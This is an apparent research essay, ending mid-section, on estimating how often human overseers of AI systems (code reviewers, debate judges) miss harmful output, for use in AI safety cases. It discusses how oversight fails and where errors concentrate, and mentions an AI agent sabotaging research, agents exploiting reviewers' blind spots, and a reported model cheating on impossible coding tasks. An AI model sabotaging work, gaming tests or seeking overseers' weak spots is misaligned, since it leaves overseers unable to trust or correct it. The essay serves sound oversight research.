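# Estimating overseer error rates for AI safety cases with structured expert judgment

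## Safety cases, human overseers and expert elicitation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and AI companies have begun to write similar documents for their most capable models. Some of these arguments depend on a person checking the AI system's output, and hold only if that person catches enough of the problems. Such an argument therefore needs an estimate of how often the checking fails, but good data on that are scarce.

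Expert elicitation is one way to fill such a gap. Experts use probabilities to state what they believe about an unknown quantity and how sure they are. There are several procedures for collecting and combining their answers. One, Roger Cooke's classical model, tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who score well.

### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in many industries had meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow the rules without carefully examining whether its own system was safe. A safety case requires the firm to address that question directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, given in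 its online guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in one particular use and setting.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied safety cases to the most capable general-purpose models. They give a safety case four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. Their example objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope includes who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. All of them presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

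No single test could establish an objective like that, so the writer of a safety case breaks the top claim into smaller and smaller claims until a test result, a proof or a survey can support each one. For example, the writer might divide the claim that an AI agent will not leak customer records into two smaller claims, that the agent has no internet connection and that a member of staff reads every file before it leaves the building. An argument has to link each level to the next, and here it must include a further claim that files and the internet are the only ways records could get out. Safety engineers also write down defeaters, which are possible facts that would undercut the evidence, such as the member of staff having three hundred files to read each day and skimming them.

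AI developers are some way from doing this to the standard of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and the headings express likelihood in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model at release, when they should shape its development from the start. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge, there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think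 they do.

### A safety case that depends on human judges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has worked out in some detail a safety case that relies heavily on human judgment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. They consider the risk that the agent might sabotage the research by faking data or slipping false claims into its results. Their sketch sets out an argument that a developer might one day make and marks the missing pieces. AISI writes such sketches to find the gaps and pass them to researchers who can work on them, according to its research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*.

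The agent's training method is debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy, because a capable opponent will expose a false answer.

The developer would have to defend four key claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. Technically, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
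2. A system that plays the game this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above a second, larger bound, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim depends on the error bound. The authors assume that sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and compare it with the number they would expect from the agent in one run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 2,000 actions and that successful sabotage needs 100 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the expected number is 20 and the claim looks safe, but at 10% it is 200 and the claim fails. For a real safety case, the authors would want probability distributions over ε and Z instead of single values.

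ε is a property of the AI system, and the human judges enter one step earlier, beneath the second claim. Nobody can check many of the agent's answers directly. The authors therefore compare debate with an ideal procedure that would be far too expensive to run: lay out every possible argument and counterargument, and have a judge rule on every line of them. Debate should reach the same verdict by following one line. But the ideal procedure finds the truth only if the judges rule correctly, and the authors call this assumption "good human input". It has two parts, since in the sketch a trained model stands in for the human judges. The people's own judgment must have bounded systematic error (error that recurs on the same kind of case, so that more judging does not average it out), and the model must imitate the people faithfully.

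Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer support the part of the safety case about people with trial debates and, in fields like mathematics, a comparison of human rulings with known answers. The defeaters they list are that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions with no checkable answer, that the judges may have unnoticed biases, and that it is unclear how low systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they do not think anyone could make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques.

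In the discussion under the research agenda, AISI's researchers consider a weaker assumption, that judges are wrong on some unknown ε-fraction of queries. They describe changing the debate protocol so that it reports uncertainty whenever errors on a fraction of that size could flip the answer. The developer would then not need to know where the judges go wrong, but would still have to state how large the fraction is.

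### Who counts as an overseer

An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or report them. Some overseers, such as debate judges, rate outputs during training. The most common form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters say which of a model's answers they prefer and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. A rater's mistake can therefore lead to more bad answers, because the model is trained on it.

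Other overseers review an agent's work while it is in use. They include engineers who read a code change before accepting it and staff who receive an alert when a monitoring program flags suspicious activity. Auditors examine a whole system, often before release, for dangerous abilities or signs of deception. These people do work that differs a good deal, and they will fail in different ways. A rater may see hundreds of short answers in a day, while an auditor may spend weeks on one model.

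A developer cannot safely assume that human overseers are competent, or infer their competence from their qualifications. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgment enters at every stage of alignment training and that its cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They list weaknesses such as limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. Specialists also differ over how serious the problem is. AISI says researchers widely disagree about whether human preferences can hold up to strong models.

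Where overseer accuracy has been measured, the results give little support to estimates made without data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including transcripts of possibly deceptive models and plans that an agent might carry out. They treated three raters as a committee and took their most common answer. Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items. Accuracy varied greatly by task, and the committees recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe.

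Help from an AI model did not reliably make raters more accurate. One form of help gave raters up to three candidate answers with reasons. Another divided the task into subtasks and filled in most of the answers. On the unsafe plans, accuracy was 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks, so the miss rate (the share of bad outputs that an overseer wrongly accepts) was about 19% and 15%, compared with 10% without help. Few people would have guessed this from a description of the tools. The authors caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

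Shi and colleagues' figure of 62.5% is not suitable for direct use in a safety case, because they deliberately chose tasks on which AI models do poorly and recruited their raters from an online pool. A company's own security engineers, reading code they know, might do much better. The study does establish that overseer reliability is an empirical premise. It depends on the people, the task and the tools, and a developer needs a source for any value they assign to it.

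*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason for developers not to rely on correcting a rough estimate of overseer error rates later. Science has often recovered from bad judgment because researchers could build on a mistaken idea, watch it fail and revise it. With a dangerous AI system, however, an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. If that is right, the estimate has to be good enough, and its uncertainty stated accurately enough, by the time the developer makes the release decision.

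### Probabilities from experts

Some probabilities are frequencies, such as the accident rate an insurer calculates from the records of a million drivers. No such records exist for a new kind of reviewer checking a new kind of agent, so analysts here use probability to mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives a 70% probability that tomorrow's drive to the airport will take less than an hour is reporting how strongly they expect it. The statement has a definite meaning even though the drive will happen only once. For example, it commits the speaker to regarding 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the drive takes less than an hour.

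Experts usually estimate an unknown quantity by giving a few percentiles. Suppose the driver's 5th percentile for the journey is 35 minutes, the 50th is 50 minutes and the 95th is 90 minutes. This means the driver sees a 5% chance that the journey takes less than 35 minutes, a 50% chance that it takes less than 50, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 90. The three percentiles roughly describe the driver's probability distribution.

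One journey can hardly show whether these percentiles were good, but twenty journeys to different places, each with its own three percentiles, begin to show it. A driver is calibrated if the true times fall where the percentiles imply: about one of the twenty below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. If six fall above the 95th, the driver is probably overconfident. A driver who ignores the destination and quotes the same wide range every time, based on a year of past journeys, could be well calibrated but of little use to a passenger with a flight to catch. The classical model scores experts both on calibration and on how narrow their distributions are.

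A single best estimate leaves out how uncertain the expert is. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a report from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, warns that important decisions may rest on single figures about which the experts are very unsure. An expert who puts the miss rate of a company's code reviewers at 10% might, if asked for percentiles, give 2%, 10% and 40%, and a safety case that can tolerate a 10% miss rate may fail at 40%. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applies its guidance on uncertainty to all of its scientific assessments, partly because people who act on a conclusion need to know how certain it is.

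Structured expert judgment is any documented procedure that elicits experts' uncertainty as probability distributions and combines them. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2024), a report on training in EFSA's methods, names three main procedures. In the Sheffield method, the experts work towards a shared distribution through discussion. In the Delphi method, they answer individually, see feedback from the group and answer again. The Cooke method combines their separate answers using a formula that weights experts by their measured performance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists structured expert judgment among the elements of an AI safety case.

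The person a safety case most needs to persuade is often outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of the arguments in Anthropic's August report for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with that kind of access cannot test a company's overseers themselves, so they would have to either trust or reject a miss rate that the company's staff had simply estimated. If the estimate came from a panel of experts, and the company published the panel's record on questions with known answers, reviewers could inspect that record. It is much less clear whether a good record would give them reason to accept the panel's estimate of how often overseers fail, which nobody can yet check against adequate data.

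## What an overseer error rate measures

Suppose an AI agent submits 10,000 code changes a month to a company's software. One change in 1,000 has a harmful flaw, or ten a month, and one person reviews each change before it goes into use. If the reviewers miss 2% of the harmful changes, 0.2 a month get through on average, or one every five months. If they miss 12%, 1.2 a month get through. The developer's safety case allows 0.1 a month, which requires a miss rate of 1% or less.

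A panel of experts could estimate the miss rate, but only if they all estimate the same thing. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which only clearer wording removes. Experts who mean different things by "error rate" will give different numbers even if they expect the same events, and no method of weighting their answers can correct this.

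### Misses, false alarms and totals

The miss rate is the fraction of harmful changes that reviewers accept, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of acceptable changes that they reject. Both rates count only the changes that reviewers see.

If 0.1% of changes are harmful, the miss rate is 2% and the false alarm rate is 5%, reviewers make the wrong decision on about 5% of all changes. This is close to the false alarm rate because nearly all the changes are acceptable, so nearly all the mistakes are false alarms. About 1 in 47,000 of the changes they approve is harmful. An expert could reasonably call 2%, 5% or 1 in 47,000 the error rate. Overall accuracy is especially misleading here because a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every harmful change.

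Reviewers can often lower one rate, while raising the other, by becoming more or less willing to approve. When an AI model helped the raters studied by Shi and colleagues, they recognised fewer unsafe plans but judged safe plans more accurately. False alarms also matter to a safety case, though less directly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers would reject about 500 acceptable changes a month to catch ten harmful ones, and a company might respond by pressing them to approve more.

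Both rates are per decision, but the developer's limit applies to a period of use. If misses are independent, reviewers with a miss rate of exactly 1% have about a 10% chance of letting at least one harmful change through in a month, and about a 70% chance over a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage one harmful change can do. Buhl and colleagues restrict their debate argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Roughly, they multiply the worst loss from a single decision by the delay before retraining can correct the system, and require the result to be small compared with everything at stake. An average miss rate is useful there. If one bad change could expose every customer's account, an average would not be enough, and the developer would need an argument about the worst change.

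### An unknown frequency

The reviewers' miss rate is an unknown fact about the world, distinct from an expert's uncertainty about it. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "probability" for both. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) call the outcome of repeated trials a frequency and a person's degree of belief a probability. A frequency is an objective number even if the trials are only a thought experiment.

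They illustrate the difference with a coin. A person can state the chance of heads on the next toss with one number. To predict the percentage of heads in 10,000 tosses, the person needs a curve showing how strongly they believe in each possible percentage. The mean of the curve gives the chance of heads on the next toss, but that chance isn't enough to work out the curve.

A safety case needs the whole probability curve for the error rate, not just its average. For example, an engineer on the panel might be sure that the reviewers miss 2% of harmful changes. A security researcher might think there is a 90% chance that they miss practically none and a 10% chance that they miss 20%, because the agent may have a bad habit that reviewers overlook. Both would put the chance that the next harmful change gets through at 2%, so they would seem to agree if asked only for that number. But the engineer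 is certain that the reviewers exceed the developer's 1% limit, while the researcher thinks they probably meet it, with a one in ten chance that they let through two harmful changes a month, twenty times what the safety case allows.

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry routinely use this approach. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission show a curve for an unknown rate, with a median of 4.6 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 100,000.

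Cooke and Goossens suggest asking experts for a count, and advise against questions like "What is your uncertainty about the probability of a miss?" An expert may take "probability" to mean their own degree of belief, and uncertainty about that has no clear meaning, since uncertainty concerns things one might observe. To learn about pump failures, for example, the analyst describes 1,000,000 motor-driven pumps of a given power and asks how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of elicitation guidelines, lists five that recommend asking about observable quantities.

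### Random and systematic error

Some overseer errors are random. A reviewer might miss a flaw one day that they would have caught on another, and a second look tends to correct such mistakes. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of case. If nobody on the team knows that a certain library function is unsafe, every reviewer will approve the changes that use it, however many times they look.

Random and systematic misses can produce the same miss rate, but a second reviewer reduces only the random ones. If a 2% miss rate is entirely random, a second reviewer who works independently cuts it to 0.04%. If the team misses 2% of harmful flaws because it cannot see flaws of that kind, a second reviewer from the team leaves the rate at 2%. Most teams will fall in between, depending on how often both reviewers miss the same flaws.

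Some overseer error is likely to be systematic. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of error. Voudouris and colleagues add that people's judgments shift with context, that people disagree about values, and that they have a limited ability to reason about what would happen in different circumstances.

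Most of these weaknesses clearly apply to code review. For example, a reviewer may check that a change works but never consider what would happen if a user entered something unexpected. Contested values are an exception, because when reasonable people disagree about whether an output is bad, there is no agreed fact for the reviewer to get wrong. The miss rate then has no definite value until someone sets a standard for what counts as bad.

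AISI points out that an auditor may see material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. In the example, a reviewer who reads 50 changes a day would see a harmful one about once every 20 working days. The question to the panel must therefore state how rare the flaws are, or some experts will imagine a reviewer who expects to find a flaw.

Bias can also come from the way the agent presents its work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they check the output of models more capable than themselves. A reviewer who has read the agent's note that a change "only tidies the formatting" may look for confirmation of that and find it.

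An average hides all of this. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees that could choose from up to three candidate answers from an AI model were right on 61.7% of items, against 62.5% without help. But on the items that the model got wrong, where a human check could have corrected it, their accuracy was 20.6%, against 36.7% without help. The overall figures were close because the committees did better with help on the items that the model got right, which nearly cancelled the loss.

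In the code example, the average miss rate can change while the reviewers stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the agent's harmful flaws are of familiar kinds, such as a missing password check, and that reviewers miss 1% of these and 21% of the unfamiliar ones. The average miss rate is then 2%. If the share of unfamiliar flaws rises to 55%, the average rises to 12%. A panel that gives a miss rate is therefore also judging, perhaps without noticing, what kinds of flaw the agent will produce.

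### Irving's argument about where errors fall

The ideal procedure behind debate would ask human judges a vast number of questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then at AISI, examines what happens when those judges are fallible. Asking enough questions can overcome random error. But if the judges are systematically wrong about something, the procedure has to reach the answer through other questions, which Irving considers a lot to demand.

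He proposes the weaker assumption that the judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that we don't know which ones. The fraction is measured over a distribution of questions, μ, which specifies how often each kind of question comes up.

Irving then changes the debate to tolerate this much error. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that covers at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human judge's answers to them with any others. In effect, Bob places the judge's errors where they most damage Alice's argument. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such placement. Irving is less sure what can be proved for debaters with realistic limits.

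The protocol depends on the question distribution μ, for which Irving describes two candidates that he calls "super different". One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which is the questions the trained debaters actually put to the judges. Training could lead the debaters to concentrate on strange questions that hardly ever arise naturally, all of which might fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on natural questions would then be accurate but give no assurance of safety.

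The same applies to the code reviewers. They might miss 2% of the harmful flaws that human programmers normally make. If every harmful flaw the agent makes is of the kind they miss, they will miss all ten a month, 100 times the developer's limit. The 2% figure would still be correct for code written by people.

Errors can become concentrated in this way even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, training for human approval concentrates an agent's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Continuing the invented figures, suppose an agent starts with 95 familiar flaws and five unfamiliar ones. Reviewers reject the familiar flaws, so training removes 91 of them but leaves all five unfamiliar ones. The agent's code now has nine harmful flaws instead of 100, but the reviewers' miss rate has risen from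 2% to 12%. A developer who still used the old rate would expect about 0.2 of the nine flaws to get through, when the correct figure is about 1.1. An agent deliberately trying to get a flaw past the reviewers could do worse damage by searching for their weak spots.

Reviewers may also never think to look for some of the agent's mistakes. In the paper's example, an agent names a test file "scheming\_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The mistake is trivial to fix, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer might not check for it.

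In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check the judges' answers against. Irving offered two partial solutions. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time will give more accurate answers, which can help the developer estimate ε if μ is also known. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, and then lower it slightly. The comparison with a better team can reveal only the errors that the better team avoids. Irving concedes that tuning ε "isn't amazing", and it does not measure human error.

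Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the whole model of error was too simple. He wrote that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. He is right that one number for ε leaves this out. An expert on a panel can at least account for these conditions when choosing percentiles, if the question is clear about which ones to consider.

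### Two hard cases

A reviewer who is short of time may notice a flaw and approve the change anyway. This counts as a miss because the safety case depends on what gets into the software. It would not count if the reviewer reported the flaw in time for a colleague to remove it before release. An expert who considers only whether reviewers notice flaws will underestimate the miss rate. If reviewers notice 99% of harmful flaws but approve 3% of those they notice, the miss rate is about 4%, four times the limit.

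A harder case is a flaw that no available expert would recognise. A company might define a harmful change as one that its senior engineers would judge harmful, because it can check that. Suppose that no one can recognise 50 of every 1,000 harmful flaws, and that reviewers miss 1% of the other 950. The reviewers then let through about 6% of all harmful flaws, but the company's definition excludes the 50 and gives a miss rate of 1%, just within the limit.

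The definition should therefore rest on what the flaw can do. In its research on human supervision, AISI similarly assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately. Cooke and Goossens allow hypothetical measurements that nobody could carry out in practice, as long as they are physically possible. A thorough attack on the software by someone who already knew about the flaw would qualify.

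Including these flaws in the error rate does not tell the experts how many there are. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar objection from critics of reactor studies, who worried most about accidents nobody had thought of. They replied by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its frequency too, starting from the evidence that no such accident had yet happened. This works less well for reviewers, because an unforeseen kind of reactor accident would usually be noticed, but an unrecognised flaw could have been in the code for years. Experts who take this possibility seriously will have to give a high 95th percentile, with little evidence for how high it should be.

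### Wording the target question

The target question is the one the panel meets to answer. Cooke and Goossens divide everything that could affect the answer into facts given in the question and facts left unknown. In their example, a question about weather gives the cloud cover, and an expert objects that it matters whether the clouds are high or low. The analyst replies that their height is unknown and that the expert's percentiles should allow for both. The question about code review should include the reviewers' experience, tools and workload, which specialists in human reliability call performance shaping factors, but leave open how tired a reviewer is on a given day.

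An unknown that varies from case to case has a different effect from one that is fixed. Cooke and Goossens discuss radioactive particles settling on pasture, at a speed that depends on the species of grass. The differences between species are part of the natural variation if the pasture contains many species, but part of the expert's uncertainty if it contains only one and nobody knows which. A reviewer's tiredness resembles the mixed pasture, since good and bad days largely average out over thousands of reviews. The agent's tendency to produce a certain kind of flaw resembles the single unknown species. If experts average over all the agents that the company might have built, their percentiles will be too close together, so the question must make them imagine the same agent throughout.

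The number of harmful changes in the question also has to be large. With only ten, luck would obscure the rate, because reviewers with a true miss rate of 1% would miss none at all about nine times in ten. With 10,000, the count divided by 10,000 is very close to the rate itself, and the developer's limit corresponds to 100 misses. A separate question about acceptable changes would supply the false alarm rate. For the miss rate, the panel could receive this question:

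> A company uses one fixed version of an AI coding agent for a month. The agent submits 10,000 changes to the company's software, and 1 in 1,000 has a harmful flaw, meaning one that an outsider who knew about it could use to read customer data, take control of a server or shut down the service, whether or not anyone ever discovers it. One software engineer reviews each change. The engineers have worked on this software for at least two years and review about 50 changes a day. They have the results of the company's usual automated tests and no other AI help. They know that harmful flaws are rare, but not which changes contain them. Suppose the company repeats this month, with the same agent and the same engineers, until the agent has submitted 10,000 harmful changes, and nobody remembers or learns from earlier repetitions. How many of the 10,000 go into use because the reviewer approves them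 without correcting the flaw or reporting it in time to stop the release? This number includes cases in which the reviewer notices the flaw and approves the change anyway, and cases in which no expert would recognise the flaw. What are your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for this number, allowing for your uncertainty about what kinds of flaw this agent produces, whether they tend to be kinds that reviewers overlook (by design or as a result of training), and how tired and rushed the reviewers are?

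## How far testing the overseers directly can go

Before convening a panel, a developer could test the reviewers by planting harmful flaws in some of the changes, counting how many the reviewers approve, and removing the flaws before release. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, software required in many countries that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the picture learns at once that it was a test, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score drops too low must retrain.

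### How many planted flaws a test needs

Suppose the reviewers miss each planted flaw with probability p, independently of the others. Their chance of catching all n flaws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, they have a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row, and if p is higher, the chance is smaller. Statisticians therefore say that a clean run of 300 supports an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate with 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

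The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the value at which a clean run has a 5% chance. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If the reviewers miss two flaws, the calculation has to add the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses. For small p the total is close to e^(−np) × (1 + np + (np)²/2), which falls to 5% when np is about 6.3, so the limit is about 6.3/n. Two misses out of 300 therefore support a limit of only 2.1%, although the observed rate is 0.67%.

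| Limit on the miss rate | Planted flaws needed if reviewers miss none | Planted flaws needed if they miss two | Time to plant enough, if they miss none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 630 | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 | 25 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 63,000 | 250 years |

The agent makes 10,000 changes a month, and the times are based on the developer planting one flaw in every 1,000. This doubles the number of harmful changes but keeps them rare. At this rate, testing even the 1% limit takes two and a half years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the agent.

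Good reviewers can easily fail the test. A team with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching 300 flaws in a row. Allowing two misses in 630 flaws raises that team's chance of passing to 39%, but needs about twice as many flaws. The developer has to choose the rule in advance, because one who keeps adding flaws after each miss until the result looks good will sometimes pass a team that should fail.

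All of these numbers also hold only if each flaw is a separate test of the reviewers. Suppose the 300 flaws are of 20 kinds, 15 of each, and the reviewers' errors are systematic, so they catch either every flaw of a kind or none. The developer has then in effect run only 20 tests, and a perfect score supports a limit no lower than about 14%. An agent's flaws may well cluster like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors in AI-generated work are likely to be more correlated than people's, because copies of a model share their weights and training data.

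### What rarity does to reviewers

A developer could shorten the test by planting a flaw in every second change. Reviewers would then need to read only 600 changes to encounter 300 flaws, which is 12 days' work for one person. But people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, so this test could understate how often reviewers miss flaws when flaws are rare.

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from a planted test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists, who together missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of the same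 radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their daily work were visible, since all six readers found seven of them in the later session and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Cancers were rarer in daily work, but the radiologists also knew during the later session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. That is plausible, although people may also concentrate harder for three hours when they know a researcher will mark their answers. The 30% miss rate is also imprecise, because it comes from 15 misses in 50 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval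 of about 18% to 45%.

Other experiments leave little doubt about the direction of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. A test with frequent flaws may therefore measure reviewers' skill quite well but underestimate their miss rate in daily work, where flaws are rarer and the same people will let more doubtful cases go.

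The size of the effect in code review is much harder to predict. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and code reviewers seldom find out so quickly. On the other hand, rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials in most of the experiments, and the shift grew as the gap between the rare and common conditions widened. A reviewer who sees one harmful change in 1,000 faces a lower rate than nearly all of these experiments tested, and is reading code rather than searching a picture.

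Using several reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

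### How a planted flaw differs from a real one

Testing can change the miss rate it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. The students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each with a T that a message pointed out afterwards, or gave the students a block of practice with frequent targets. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets of the same kind.

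For code review, this means the reviewers may improve while the developer is planting flaws and get worse again when it stops. The developer could prevent that by planting flaws indefinitely. But the reviewers would probably improve most at catching flaws like the planted ones, so the measured rate would still make them look more reliable than they are.

Epping and colleagues saw a similar change among 290 people labelling cell images on a commercial platform. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the ordinary images, the ones the platform wanted labelled. The researchers varied only the share of cancerous cells among the test images, which came with the correct answer. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in experiments that adding known cancers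 to a screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

People may also behave differently because they know someone is checking. In the hospital, no radiologist reported recognising a planted case, but software engineers work on the same code for years and talk to one another, so they would probably notice planted cases within weeks. Stakes affect how carefully people treat advice from an AI model. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting ignorance, and gave more wrong answers with greater confidence. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately. Reviewers who suspect they are being tested have a similar reason to be careful.

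Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for specific objects and for anything in a broad category at the same time. When the broad-category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. Even when both types were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%, respectively. Similarly, a reviewer checking for a missing password check has a more specific target than one checking for "anything an attacker could use".

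The developer could make the test more realistic by planting flaws that AI agents have actually produced. There are many examples of bad behaviour to copy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. But the developer can copy only flaws that somebody has caught, so the test would leave out those that have always gone unnoticed, which matter most for the miss rate.

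### Measured error rates of people judging AI output

Debate judges are among the few overseers whose error rates researchers have measured directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological topic that few people know well, such as mirror life. In the main debate condition, each judge gave an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The share of judges who were wrong fell from 58.7% before the debate to 42.4% after it.

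The first of those figures is high by design, because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges were wrong 51.3% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Combining several judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, reduced the error rate to 34.7%. Confidence was a useful but limited signal, since a quarter of the judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were still wrong.

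In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick might have a smaller effect.

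Judges in the same experiment were wrong 37% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 59% of the time when it spoke second. This gap could indicate a serious weakness in the format, but it may also partly reflect two stories being harder than the other two, since the experiment used only four stories and each had a fixed speaking order.

Other experiments recorded the mistakes of people who had advice from an AI model:

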